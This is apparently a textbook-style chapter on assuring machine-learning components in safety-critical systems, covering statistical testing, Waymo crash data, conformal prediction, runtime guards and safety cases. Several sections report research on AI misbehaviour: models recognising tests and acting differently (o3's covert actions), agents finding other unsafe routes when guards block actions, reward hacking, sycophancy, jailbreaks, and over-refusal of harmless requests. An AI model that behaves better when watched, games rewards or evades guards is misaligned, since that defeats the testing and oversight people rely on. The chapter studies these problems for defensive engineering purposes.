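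Waymo's reduction in injury crashes remains large under different human benchmarks. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, which could bias the comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92 percent fewer than all vehicles.

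Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper limit on their death rate at 95 percent confidence would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human average. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to deaths on city streets.

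The fall in serious injuries is indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too, since the same kinds of crash cause both. This assumes that no rare failure kills people without first causing a noticeable rise in injuries. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public could demand cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold reduction in the death rate would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death.

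Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that an average can hide an unacceptable pattern of harm. He imagines driverless cars cutting annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but with every death that of a child hit on a crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light, which would be unacceptable whatever the total. Crash statistics by type and by victim are therefore as important as the overall rate, although the estimate for each category is less precise because it is based on fewer crashes.

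### How the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, that testers recognise failures, and that neither the system nor its surroundings change in a way that matters. Each assumption can fail without any sign in the test results.

A failure rate depends on both the system and its operational profile, the mix of conditions in which it is used. A driving system that fails on one dry trip in a million and one wet trip in a thousand will fail about 11 times per million trips in tests where 1 percent of trips are wet, but about 300 times per million in a city where 30 percent are wet. This difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use is called distribution shift. Waymo acknowledges that its data include no appreciable snowfall, and in July 2026 it announced that it was preparing to drive without humans in Denver, where it snows every winter.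 Its record elsewhere is weak evidence about driving in snow. Testers can reweight their results if they know how often each condition occurs, but they still need to know which conditions matter and run enough tests in each.

The test oracle can also miss failures. If it catches only a share *d* of them, the testers need about ln(1/α)/(*pd*) tests. An oracle that misses nine failures in ten raises the number of tests needed from 2,995 to about 30,000. If the oracle misses every failure of one kind, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

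Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that even a simple decision can be hard to judge, using the example of a monitor that can override a car's planned move. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually by simulation, and the simulation may be wrong. Logs can also leave out whether the monitor braked unnecessarily or failed to brake when it should have. Salako and Muhammad found that assessments based on such incomplete logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when assessors try to be conservative.

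Using past data to predict failure rates also assumes that the world and the system stay the same. Roads change, sensors drift, and other drivers learn how driverless cars behave. Koopman points out that past data become less predictive with every software update, equipment change and new area. Waymo pools the miles from all of its software versions because each version alone would have too few. Its record is therefore good evidence about the series of versions, but weaker evidence about the latest one. Waymo relies on a separate safety review to approve each release.

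The failure rate under ordinary use hardly matters when someone is attacking the system. The Go program KataGo beats human professionals but often loses to programs trained to attack it. An attacker shifts the operational profile entirely onto inputs where the system fails. Random testing can show that such inputs are rare, but an attacker needs only one and can search for it, often using the system's responses.

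### Models that recognise tests

A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and reduce their pollution only during the test. The testing was competent, but it measured a mode of operation the cars seldom used on the road.

Language models can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone programming them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models do this, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both did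 better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats.

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test, as OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found in 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and by altering this reasoning, the researchers found that such awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models had begun to distinguish tests from deployment more often, which makes testing before release less reliable.

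Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test, and it recognises a share *r* of tests. Only *n*(1 − *r*) of the *n* tests then provide any evidence. If *r* is 90 percent, 2,995 tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 300, which supports a claim of at most one failure in a hundred instead of one in a thousand. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so testers don't know *r* and can't correct for this precisely. More realistic tests help. Checking samples of real use also helps, but any harm may already have happened by then.

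### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A company may test a model on thousands of prompts and then receive billions from users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, proposes a way to estimate how the model will behave across the larger number. Testers can use a model's output probabilities to calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is, even if they never see it. The researchers did this for many prompts and studied the riskiest ones. The highest probability rose in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grew, so they could extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts.

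Each prompt has some probability of producing a particular harmful answer, and *p*_max is the highest such probability among *m* prompts. Extreme value theory suggests that −ln *p*_max often falls as a power of *m*. For example, if *p*_max is 0.01 percent for 1,000 prompts and 1 percent for 100,000, then −ln *p*_max halves from 9.2 to 4.6 as the number of prompts grows a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, it will halve again to 2.3 for 10 million prompts, so at least one of those prompts will produce the harmful answer about 10 percent of the time.

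Jones and colleagues predicted behaviours such as help with dangerous chemistry for sets of prompts up to a thousand times larger than those they had tested. This gets more from each test than waiting for failures, because a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer still provides a measurement. But the method needs a definition of a bad answer, and it assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the pattern in the test results continues in the larger set. A harmful behaviour that appears only after an unusual trigger, and leaves no trace in the results for the riskiest test prompts, would make the forecast wrong. Attackers would also make it wrong because they don't choose their prompts at random.

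### Conformal prediction

Instead of estimating how often a model is wrong, engineers can have it return a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This method, conformal prediction, works with any model. Suppose a network gives a probability to each possible diagnosis for a patient, and a hospital wants the right diagnosis to be in the set 95 percent of the time:

1. Collect 999 cases with known diagnoses that the network did not train on.
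2. Score each case by 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right diagnosis, so that a high score means a bad surprise.
3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, return every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of the right diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it falls within the first 950 at least 95 percent of the time. This holds without any assumption about the network, which affects only how useful the lists of diagnoses are. A poor network returns long lists.

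The method requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Distribution shift violates this requirement, as when a hospital starts to see patients with a new disease. The 95 percent is also an average over patients. The set could contain the right diagnosis for 98 percent of common cases, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and for only 68 percent of the rest.

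Answers in ordinary language are harder to handle because there are too many possible answers to list. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto instead removed the least certain claims from a model's answer, choosing a threshold so that everything left is correct with a given probability. People still have to judge whether the claims in the sample answers are true, so the guarantee depends on their judgement and on users asking questions similar to those in the sample.

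Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data to bound the rate of rare failures. To guarantee that its prediction sets miss the right answer at most once in a million times, it needs at least 999,999 labelled cases. With fewer, the only set that meets the guarantee is the one that contains every possible answer.

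## Adding designed constraints and guards to a learned component

Testing can realistically show that a learned component fails less than once in a few thousand uses. Safety-critical systems often need a far lower failure rate, so engineers design part of the system conventionally. They can build a property into the network's structure so that it holds for any weights, or add a simpler component that checks the network while it runs.

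### Properties that hold for any weights

The comparator described earlier, which scores each item separately and then compares the scores, is antisymmetric and transitive whatever it has learned. Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*, prove this for their ranking network, DirectRanker, which computes

*r*(*a*, *b*) = τ(*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*))

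and ranks *a* at least as high as *b* when the result is zero or more. Here *g* is the learned score, and τ is any function that keeps the sign of its input and gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs. Swapping *a* and *b* reverses the sign of the difference, so it also reverses the result. If *g*(*a*) is at least *g*(*b*), and *g*(*b*) is at least *g*(*c*), then *g*(*a*) is at least *g*(*c*), so the ranking is transitive.

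The proof requires only that *g* give each item one fixed score, but it fails under small departures from the design. For example, adding a constant of 0.1 to the difference makes the result for two items scoring 0.50 and 0.55 positive in both orders (0.05 and 0.15), so whichever item comes first wins. Rounding can cause the same problem if an item's score changes slightly between comparisons. Computing each score once and storing it can prevent this.

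The design also makes training easier because the examples don't have to include both orders of a pair. *Pair2Score* (2026) uses the design with a language model that compares essays, so swapping two essays always reverses the verdict.

Forcing a comparator to be transitive is a mistake when the true preferences contain cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors. *Ranking Structured Objects with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes a comparator that does not score items separately and can learn such cycles while staying antisymmetric. Antisymmetry and transitivity also do not guarantee that a learned order is correct.

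Designers can also make a network monotonic, so that raising an input never lowers the output. One way is to use units whose outputs rise with their inputs and to allow no negative weights between them. The ACAS Xu aircraft advisory networks failed the monotonicity queries in the 2026 verification competition, but an advisory network built this way could not have failed them.

With a monotonic network, one test can cover many inputs. Suppose the limit on the pressure vessel is 50 and the comparator is monotonic in the reading. If it cuts the pump's power at a reading of 51, it also does so at every higher whole-number reading. The flawed comparator that left the pump on from 51 to 60 would fail that test.

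With ReLU units, the restriction on weights permits only functions that never bend downwards, so the output can't rise and then level off. In 1997 Joseph Sill avoided this limitation with a network that takes the largest output from several increasing functions in each group, and then the smallest of those results across the groups.

Designers can build symmetry into a network's output by averaging. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives eight versions of the same position. A program that averages the network's estimated chance of winning over all eight gets the same estimate whichever version it starts from. This requires running the network eight times, and it can't correct an error that the network makes in every version, such as misjudging a ring of stones.

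### Keeping outputs within limits

Some requirements define a set of allowed outputs for each input. A final layer can then replace any forbidden output with the nearest allowed one. *Pinet* (2025) writes this as

*y* = the point *z* in *C*(*x*) that minimises ‖*z* − *y*_raw‖²,

where *y*_raw is the network's own output and *C*(*x*) is the allowed set for input *x*. For example, suppose two heaters share a supply of 10 kilowatts and the network requests 8 for one and 6 for the other. The nearest allowed pair is 6 and 4, so the layer sends that instead.

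The method works best when the allowed set has a simple shape. *CAffNet* (2026) handles any number of straight-line limits, which may change with the input. It proves that the output always satisfies them and that the network remains a universal approximator, so the layer doesn't restrict it to a narrow class of functions. For curved limits, *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the output in repeated small steps, which under certain conditions bring it within any chosen tolerance of satisfying them. Engineers using such a layer should therefore set its limits slightly inside the real ones.

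These layers can make training harder. If the network requests 9 and 7 kilowatts instead of 8 and 6, the nearest allowed pair is still 6 and 4, so the loss is the same for both requests. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know less about how close such networks get to the best solution, particularly when the layer changes the output a lot.

Ordinary code or hardware can impose simpler limits, such as a cap on a number or a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. If every output within the limits is safe, the network can't cause the hazard. But Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would be equally safe, so engineers still have to show that the network does its job better than a conventional component.

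Software can also constrain a language model's output when the required format has a formal grammar. Before the model generates each token, the software identifies the tokens that could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest. A pharmacy system could use this method to restrict replies to a drug from a list and a dose from a permitted range. Every completed reply would then have the right form, though the drug may still be wrong for the patient.

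Blocking tokens one at a time can also distort the model's choices. Suppose a model starts 90 percent of its replies with *A* and 10 percent with *B*, and only 1 percent of the *A* replies are valid, while all of the *B* replies are. About 8 percent of the model's valid replies then start with *A*. But 90 percent of the constrained replies start with *A*, because the software can't rule it out at the first step when a valid reply might still follow. Designers should also include an option such as "unknown" in the grammar, or the model will have to give an answer even when it has no good one.

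### Training for consistency

Many properties, such as giving the same answer to a paraphrase, can't be built into a network, but developers can still encourage them during training. For a comparator, they could add a penalty of (*r*(*a*, *b*) + *r*(*b*, *a*))² to the loss, which is zero when swapping the inputs flips the sign of *r*. But a penalty of zero on every training pair doesn't guarantee antisymmetry on other pairs.

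Consistency training teaches a language model to give the same answer to a prompt when irrelevant or manipulative text is added, using the model's own answer to the plain prompt as the target. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this method on a set of disguised harmful requests. It reduced the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with from 67.8 to 2.9 percent, which still left about 31 failures in 1,068 attempts.

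The training also made the model less helpful, and it answered only 75.5 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful. A variant that matched the model's internal activations instead of its words raised this to 88.3 percent, but the model then complied with 38.1 percent of harmful requests across two test sets, compared with 5.7 percent under the first method. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

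Training on paraphrases also has mixed effects. Choi trained three small models to restate each question and check that their answer stayed the same. On mathematics, Llama 3.1 became more consistent, with the average standard deviation of its accuracy across wordings falling from 0.26 to 0.20, but its accuracy fell from 73.8 to 68.5 percent. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.4 to 40.5 percent, but it became slightly less consistent. Qwen improved on both measures. On general knowledge, all three models improved on both.

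Consistency training can also strengthen bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. Most runs reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but every method worsened sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes) more often than it reduced it. Only 12 to 42 percent of runs reduced sycophancy, depending on the method.

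One possible mechanism is selection. One of the methods generates several answers and trains the model on the one it is most confident in. If the model's confident answers are more often sycophantic, this selection makes sycophancy more common. But Africa and Mani found that selection explained little of what they observed. Much of the reduction in reward hacking came simply from training the models on their own outputs.

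Irpan and colleagues had found that two of the same methods reduced sycophancy. The results may differ because they started with ordinary models, while Africa and Mani started with models that had learned to confirm users' arithmetic. Results also depend on what the training makes consistent. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a Gemma model from producing distressed-sounding text after users repeatedly rejected its answers. Training on outputs nearly eliminated the behaviour, but all three methods that matched internal activations made it worse.

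### Guards and fallbacks

A guard is a separate and usually simpler component that checks or limits a learned component while it runs. A conventional guard can often tell whether a proposed output is safe, even though it usually can't work out the best output itself. For example, an unmanned aircraft may need a network to plan its route, but ordinary navigation software can detect when the aircraft is about to leave its permitted airspace and turn it back.

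Adelard distinguishes guards by what they monitor:

- Environment monitors check that the inputs and conditions are ones the component was designed for.
- Health monitors check the component's internal state for signs of uncertainty.
- Behaviour monitors check its outputs against limits known to be safe.

Health monitors are the hardest to rely on, because a network's confidence comes from the same weights as its answer. Adelard warns against treating that confidence as a probability in reliability calculations, and advises against relying heavily on software that detects unfamiliar inputs. If a camera system works only in good light, installing lamps may be better than trying to detect bad light. Behaviour monitors are easier to assure, but if their limits are tight, they can remove much of the benefit of using a network.

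A guard also needs a fallback, an action that is safe whenever the guard might trigger it. Stopping can be the fallback for a train, but not for an aircraft in flight. Some systems hand control to a person, which helps only if that person has time to understand the situation. When the network's output is a design or a plan, software can test it in simulation before anyone uses it. A high failure rate may then be acceptable, because rejecting a bad design does little harm.

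### One cycle of a guarded car

Suppose a learned system is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and a conventional guard with its own radar checks its decisions ten times a second. The fallback is full braking. Engineers have measured that the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. To stop, the car needs

20 × 0.3 + 20² / (2 × 8) = 6 + 25 = 31 metres.

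The engineers add a margin of 4 metres because the radar may overstate a distance by that much. One cycle could go as follows:

1. The radar reports a stationary object 36 metres ahead.
2. The learned system classifies the object as an empty cardboard box and proposes to keep driving at the same speed.
3. The guard calculates that at the next check, a tenth of a second later, the car would be 2 metres closer, at 34 metres.
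4. Stopping from there would require 35 metres including the margin, so the guard rejects the proposal and brakes.
5. The car stops 5 metres short of the reported position, and therefore at least 1 metre short of the object.

At the previous check, the object was 38 metres away. The guard let the car continue because 36 metres would still be enough for the fallback to work. The guard allows an action only if the fallback will still work afterwards, so if the fallback works at the start of a trip, it works at every later check. This holds for stationary objects whatever the learned system proposes, provided the radar detects each object in time and the engineers' measurements are right.

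On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. The car would hit the object at 12.6 metres per second (45 km/h), even though the guard's code was correct. The engineers could assume wet roads everywhere, but the guard would require 60 metres instead of 35 and would stop the car unnecessarily far more often. They could also restrict the car to dry roads.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may operate. A narrower domain makes assurance easier, as when a driverless shuttle has its own track instead of sharing a road. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests giving each guard a very narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. A selector would then activate the right guard for the conditions. The selector may need machine learning, but its task is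 much simpler than driving.

If the object in the example really was a cardboard box, the stop was unnecessary, and a car behind might have hit the braking car. Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a safety system between the driving system and the emergency brake. It would use its own learned perception to treat the box as an unknown obstruction and change lanes early. Nuclear plants similarly have a limitation system that acts before an emergency shutdown becomes necessary. The emergency system still provides the strong assurance, and the middle layer only has to make emergency interventions rare enough to tolerate.

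### When the guard needs learned perception

Radar can measure the distance to a solid object without identifying it, but many other hazards require a guard to recognise what is there and predict what it will do. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking systems had some success against rear-end collisions but none against side collisions at intersections. A guard that prevents such side collisions may need learned perception, in which case it has the same weakness as the system it guards.

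In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and then between "bicycle" and "unknown". As a result, it never correctly predicted her path. A guard with flawless rules about safe driving would also have failed if it had relied on these classifications and predictions. The car's manufacturer had fitted a separate emergency braking system, but US accident investigators found that it was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

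Proofs of local robustness don't solve this problem, because a network can be robust on an image it labels wrongly. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the guard its own sensors and an easier task. For example, the guard could detect objects without classifying them and keep the car out of a generous box around each one. They think it plausible that such a guard would be more reliable, but say it is hard to provide credible assurance for it.

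They also favour perception that works by prediction. The software would use its model of the road to predict what the sensors should detect next, and treat a large error as a reason to investigate. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanished from the sensor data, the software could infer that something had blocked the sensors' view of it, such as a white truck against bright clouds, and slow down. This would continuously check the model, but the learned parts would still have only weak assurance.

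### Two channels and shared failures

If no single component is reliable enough, engineers can use two and design the system so that either can prevent an accident. Suppose each component fails once in a thousand demands, where a demand is a situation in which the system has to act. If the failures are independent, both components fail on one demand in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

But the two channels may share a cause of failure. On the pressure vessel, a learned comparator and a conventional one fail together if both read the same frozen sensor. If a share β of each channel's failures has a common cause that disables both, the probability that both fail is

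0.001β + (0.001(1 − β))².

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail, per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |

If 10 percent of each channel's failures have a common cause, the system fails about once in ten thousand demands, a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming the channels fail independently. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help, because the common cause accounts for nearly all the system's failures.

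Channels that share no part or mistake can also fail together when some inputs are harder than others, as Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985. Suppose neither channel ever fails on 99 percent of demands, and each fails independently on one in ten of the remaining 1 percent. Each channel still fails once in a thousand demands overall, but both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of them, again one in ten thousand.

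Learned systems clearly show this pattern of failing on the same inputs. For example, most models failed the same spatial question on *Humanity's First Exam*. Different sensors, training data and network designs can reduce the overlap in failures. If inputs that are hard for one channel are easy for the other, the two can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby consider diversity useful but say its benefit is hard to estimate for a particular system. Testing can reveal a large overlap but can't confirm that the overlap is extremely small.

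### A simple channel that may be perfect

A simple second channel allows a different calculation, which Bev Littlewood and John Rushby published in 2012. Instead of estimating how often this channel fails, engineers estimate the probability that it is perfect, meaning that it will never fail on any demand. Let *p* be the probability that the learned channel fails on a random demand, and *q* the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails every time the learned one does. The probability that both fail is therefore at most

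*p* × *q*.

Engineers can multiply the learned channel's probability of failure by the probability that the simple channel has a fault, because any fault in the simple channel is there before a demand arrives. Hard demands may make both channels more likely to fail, but they can't introduce a fault into a channel that has none. If the learned channel fails once in a thousand demands and engineers are 99 percent confident that the simple one has no faults, the system's chance of failing on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

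This argument suits a short program with a proof but not a large network, because few people would assign a useful probability to the network never failing. The figure for *q* is a judgement, so it needs the same kind of support as the prior confidence used for aircraft software. Doubts about the two channels may also be linked. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that both teams worked from the same wrong pressure limit, that alone could add one in 10,000, ten times the original figure, to the probability of failure. The formula also leaves out any harm the simple channel causes by acting unnecessarily.

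### How far to trust the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby hold what they call the dependability view, that a safety argument should depend as little as possible on the learned component. The trustworthiness view is that developers can assure the component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe the choice as "safe use of AI" or "safe AI", and argue that developers have put too much effort into "safe AI".

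Bloomfield and Rushby favor guards mainly because strong assurance requires understanding how a component works, and nobody has that understanding of a large network. Guards also have a practical advantage. If a guard's proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, it remains valid after every retraining, whereas tests of the network have to be repeated. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that language models are unpredictable because they lack any explicit model of the world. That argument looks less convincing as the models improve, but the case for guards doesn't depend on it, because a more capable network is no easier to inspect.

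The best argument for the trustworthiness view is that guards can't cover everything. Some guards need learned perception themselves, and others would intervene too often for anyone to use the system unless its learned part were already good. General-purpose language models are even harder to guard, because people use them for so many purposes that no one can list all the hazards in advance. A small program can check a mathematical proof, but checking whether medical advice is sound usually takes a person or another model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both views have merit and that most systems will combine them. In practice, the two views differ on how much of a safety claim may depend on the learned part.

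Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, are harder to guard because they may respond to a blocked action by trying another. If a guard misses 1 percent of unsafe actions, independently each time, an agent that tries 100 different unsafe actions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling transactions in which guards blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This single study covers a narrow setting, but it suggests that guards for agents should check the whole task as well as each action. For example, a guard could end the task after a few blocked actions, although the agent would then finish fewer tasks.

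## Safety cases: turning evidence into an argument

Engineers write a safety case to argue, step by step from the evidence, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. A team may have proofs about some parts of the system, thousands of tests of others, and a guard around its learned component. Someone still has to decide whether these together make the system safe enough to use, and engineers set out the reasoning for that decision in the safety case.

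### From rules to arguments

Safety regulators used to rely mainly on detailed rules, such as construction codes, and operators could claim that a plant was safe because it followed them. But rules cover only the hazards their writers anticipated. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore installations submit safety cases to the regulator. Safety cases made operators responsible for finding the hazards of their own installations and arguing that they had controlled them. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes that standards for railways and cars also require safety cases, and that medical device makers increasingly need them for certification.

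*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Claims-Arguments-Evidence, one of two common notations for safety cases. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an item, such as a test report, that establishes a fact. An argument is the rule that justifies moving from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim.

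Goal Structuring Notation calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions". It also has symbols for the strategy that divides a goal into smaller ones, the context in which a goal applies, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a step (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). Both notations produce a tree with the main safety claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

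### A small case for a pedestrian detector

The claim "the car detects pedestrians" is too vague to argue for. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that engineers must define what counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of concealment at which the car must detect one, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate.

Suppose an emergency braking system works on dry town roads in daylight, at up to 50 km/h. Its camera takes ten frames a second, and a learned detector marks the pedestrians in each frame. Conventional code applies the brakes once the detector has marked a pedestrian in the car's path in three of the last five frames. The safety case's top claim is that the car hits at most one in 1,000 pedestrians who stand in its path and are in plain view from 25 metres away.

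| Claim | What supports it | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the car hits at most one such pedestrian in 1,000 | Claims 1, 2 and 3 together | Deductive |
| 1. In at least 999 of 1,000 encounters, the detector marks the pedestrian in three of the first five frames | 3,000 recorded encounters without a failure | Inductive |
| 2. Whenever the detector does this, the car stops in time | A proof about the braking code, a calculation of the stopping distance, and track tests of the brakes | Deductive, from limits that the track tests support inductively |
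| 3. The system runs only in the stated conditions | A proof that the code switches the system off outside them, and tests of the light, rain and speed sensors | Deductive, from sensor limits that the tests support inductively |

The top claim follows from the other three by logic alone. If claims 2 and 3 are true, the car can hit a pedestrian only when the detector fails, and claim 1 limits how often that happens.

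Claim 2 depends on the car's stopping distance. The car travels 7 metres in the half second that five frames take. With the brakes of the guarded car described earlier, it needs another 16 metres to stop, for a total of about 23 metres. A proof can establish that the code always sends the brake command, but engineers still have to measure how well the brakes work.

Claim 1 needs an inductive step because it could be false even if all 3,000 recordings were free of failures. The figure of 3,000 comes from the formula for failure-free testing, which requires 2,995 encounters for 95 percent confidence. The safety case must also include arguments that the recordings are a random sample of real encounters, that people labelled them correctly, and that the tested network is the one in the car.

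Burton writes the ideal version of such a claim as

*A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) for every input *i*,

where *A* describes the assumed conditions, *M* is the learned system and *G* is what it guarantees. Since nobody can prove this for a realistic system of this kind, the case argues for a weaker claim, that the probability of *G* given *A* is at least some value, here 0.999. This probability depends on the operational profile, which engineers can only estimate.

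A proof about the network could still add support to claim 1. A verifier might prove that no small change in pixel values hides the pedestrian in a given recording, but that is little evidence of how the network performs in rain. Paterson and colleagues suggest modelling fog by a single number, its density, and proving that the network's answers on the test images don't change below a certain density. Such a proof is much more useful to a safety engineer, provided the model of fog is realistic.

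### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, divides the work on a learned component into six stages and provides a template for the argument at each one (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the method independently and presents a complete safety case, published with its code and data. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The method requires 34 documents and other items even for these ideal conditions.

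The first stage determines which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. SMIRK's component must not miss pedestrians, and it must not trigger braking for anything else, because sudden braking can also cause deaths. AMLAS assumes that the system's requirements are right, so any error in them carries over into the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst accidents involved components that met their requirements but interacted in ways nobody had anticipated.

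In the second stage, the team turns these requirements into measurable targets and must show that a network meeting them would keep the system safe. SMIRK's targets include identifying pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 percent accuracy. Borg and colleagues took that figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed in simulation that it was workable. This is a weaker basis than a calculation from a tolerable collision rate.

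At the third stage, the team must show that its data are relevant to the operating conditions, cover their variety, are suitably balanced and have accurate labels. Coverage is difficult because conditions occur in many combinations. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 for 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. As an example of poor balance, they cite a system for predicting kidney failure, where 93.6 percent of the patients in the data were male. To show the effect of poor labels, they cite a study in which one model made 30 percent fewer errors when specialists settled disputed labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. SMIRK's data had very little variety in things other than pedestrians, because the simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there.

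AMLAS also requires separate verification data that the developers never see and that contain many difficult examples. These data are good for finding weaknesses, but a safety case with a numerical target, like the one above, also needs a sample that matches real use.

The fourth stage covers training. The team must justify its choice of network and settings, log its decisions, and show that the network meets the targets on internal test data. Training can fail if the network fits the development data too closely or if the team selects the final network by the wrong score. The software behind SMIRK's detector gives 90 percent of the weight to a score that rewards boxes that fit closely around pedestrians. The researchers instead chose a simpler score, which counts a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap by about half.

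At the fifth stage, an independent check must show that the network meets each target on the verification data. SMIRK has a guard that rejects objects unlike those in its training data. The table compares the network with and without this guard.

| Measure | Target | Network alone | Network with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
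| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network needed the guard to meet the target for false detections, but the guard increased the number of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. In the published counts for all distances, 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were men and 13 were women, a kind of failure that can't be found by checking an overall target.

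In the last row, the written requirement is that 99 percent of sequences have no more than one miss, but the results use a limit of 97 percent. SMIRK with its guard reached 97.7 percent, which meets only the lower limit. This result is also evidence that misses cluster. With the guard, the network missed about 2 percent of pedestrians in single frames. If those misses had been independent, only about 0.4 percent of sequences would have contained two or more, rather than 2.3 percent. A target for single frames is therefore a poor substitute for a target for whole encounters.

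The sixth stage must show that the component stays safe once it is part of the full system and in use. Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. SMIRK detected the pedestrian and the car began braking immediately in all 25, but the car hit two pedestrians. One ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the other started only 15 metres ahead. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real encounters, 25 successful detections would rule out only a detection failure rate above 11 percent.

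Deployment can also change the network itself. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that must round its detector's weights to fit the car's computer and then repeat the verification. They also report that doctors using an AI tool to diagnose prostate cancer encountered a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The tool could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This led the tool's team to revisit its hazard analysis.

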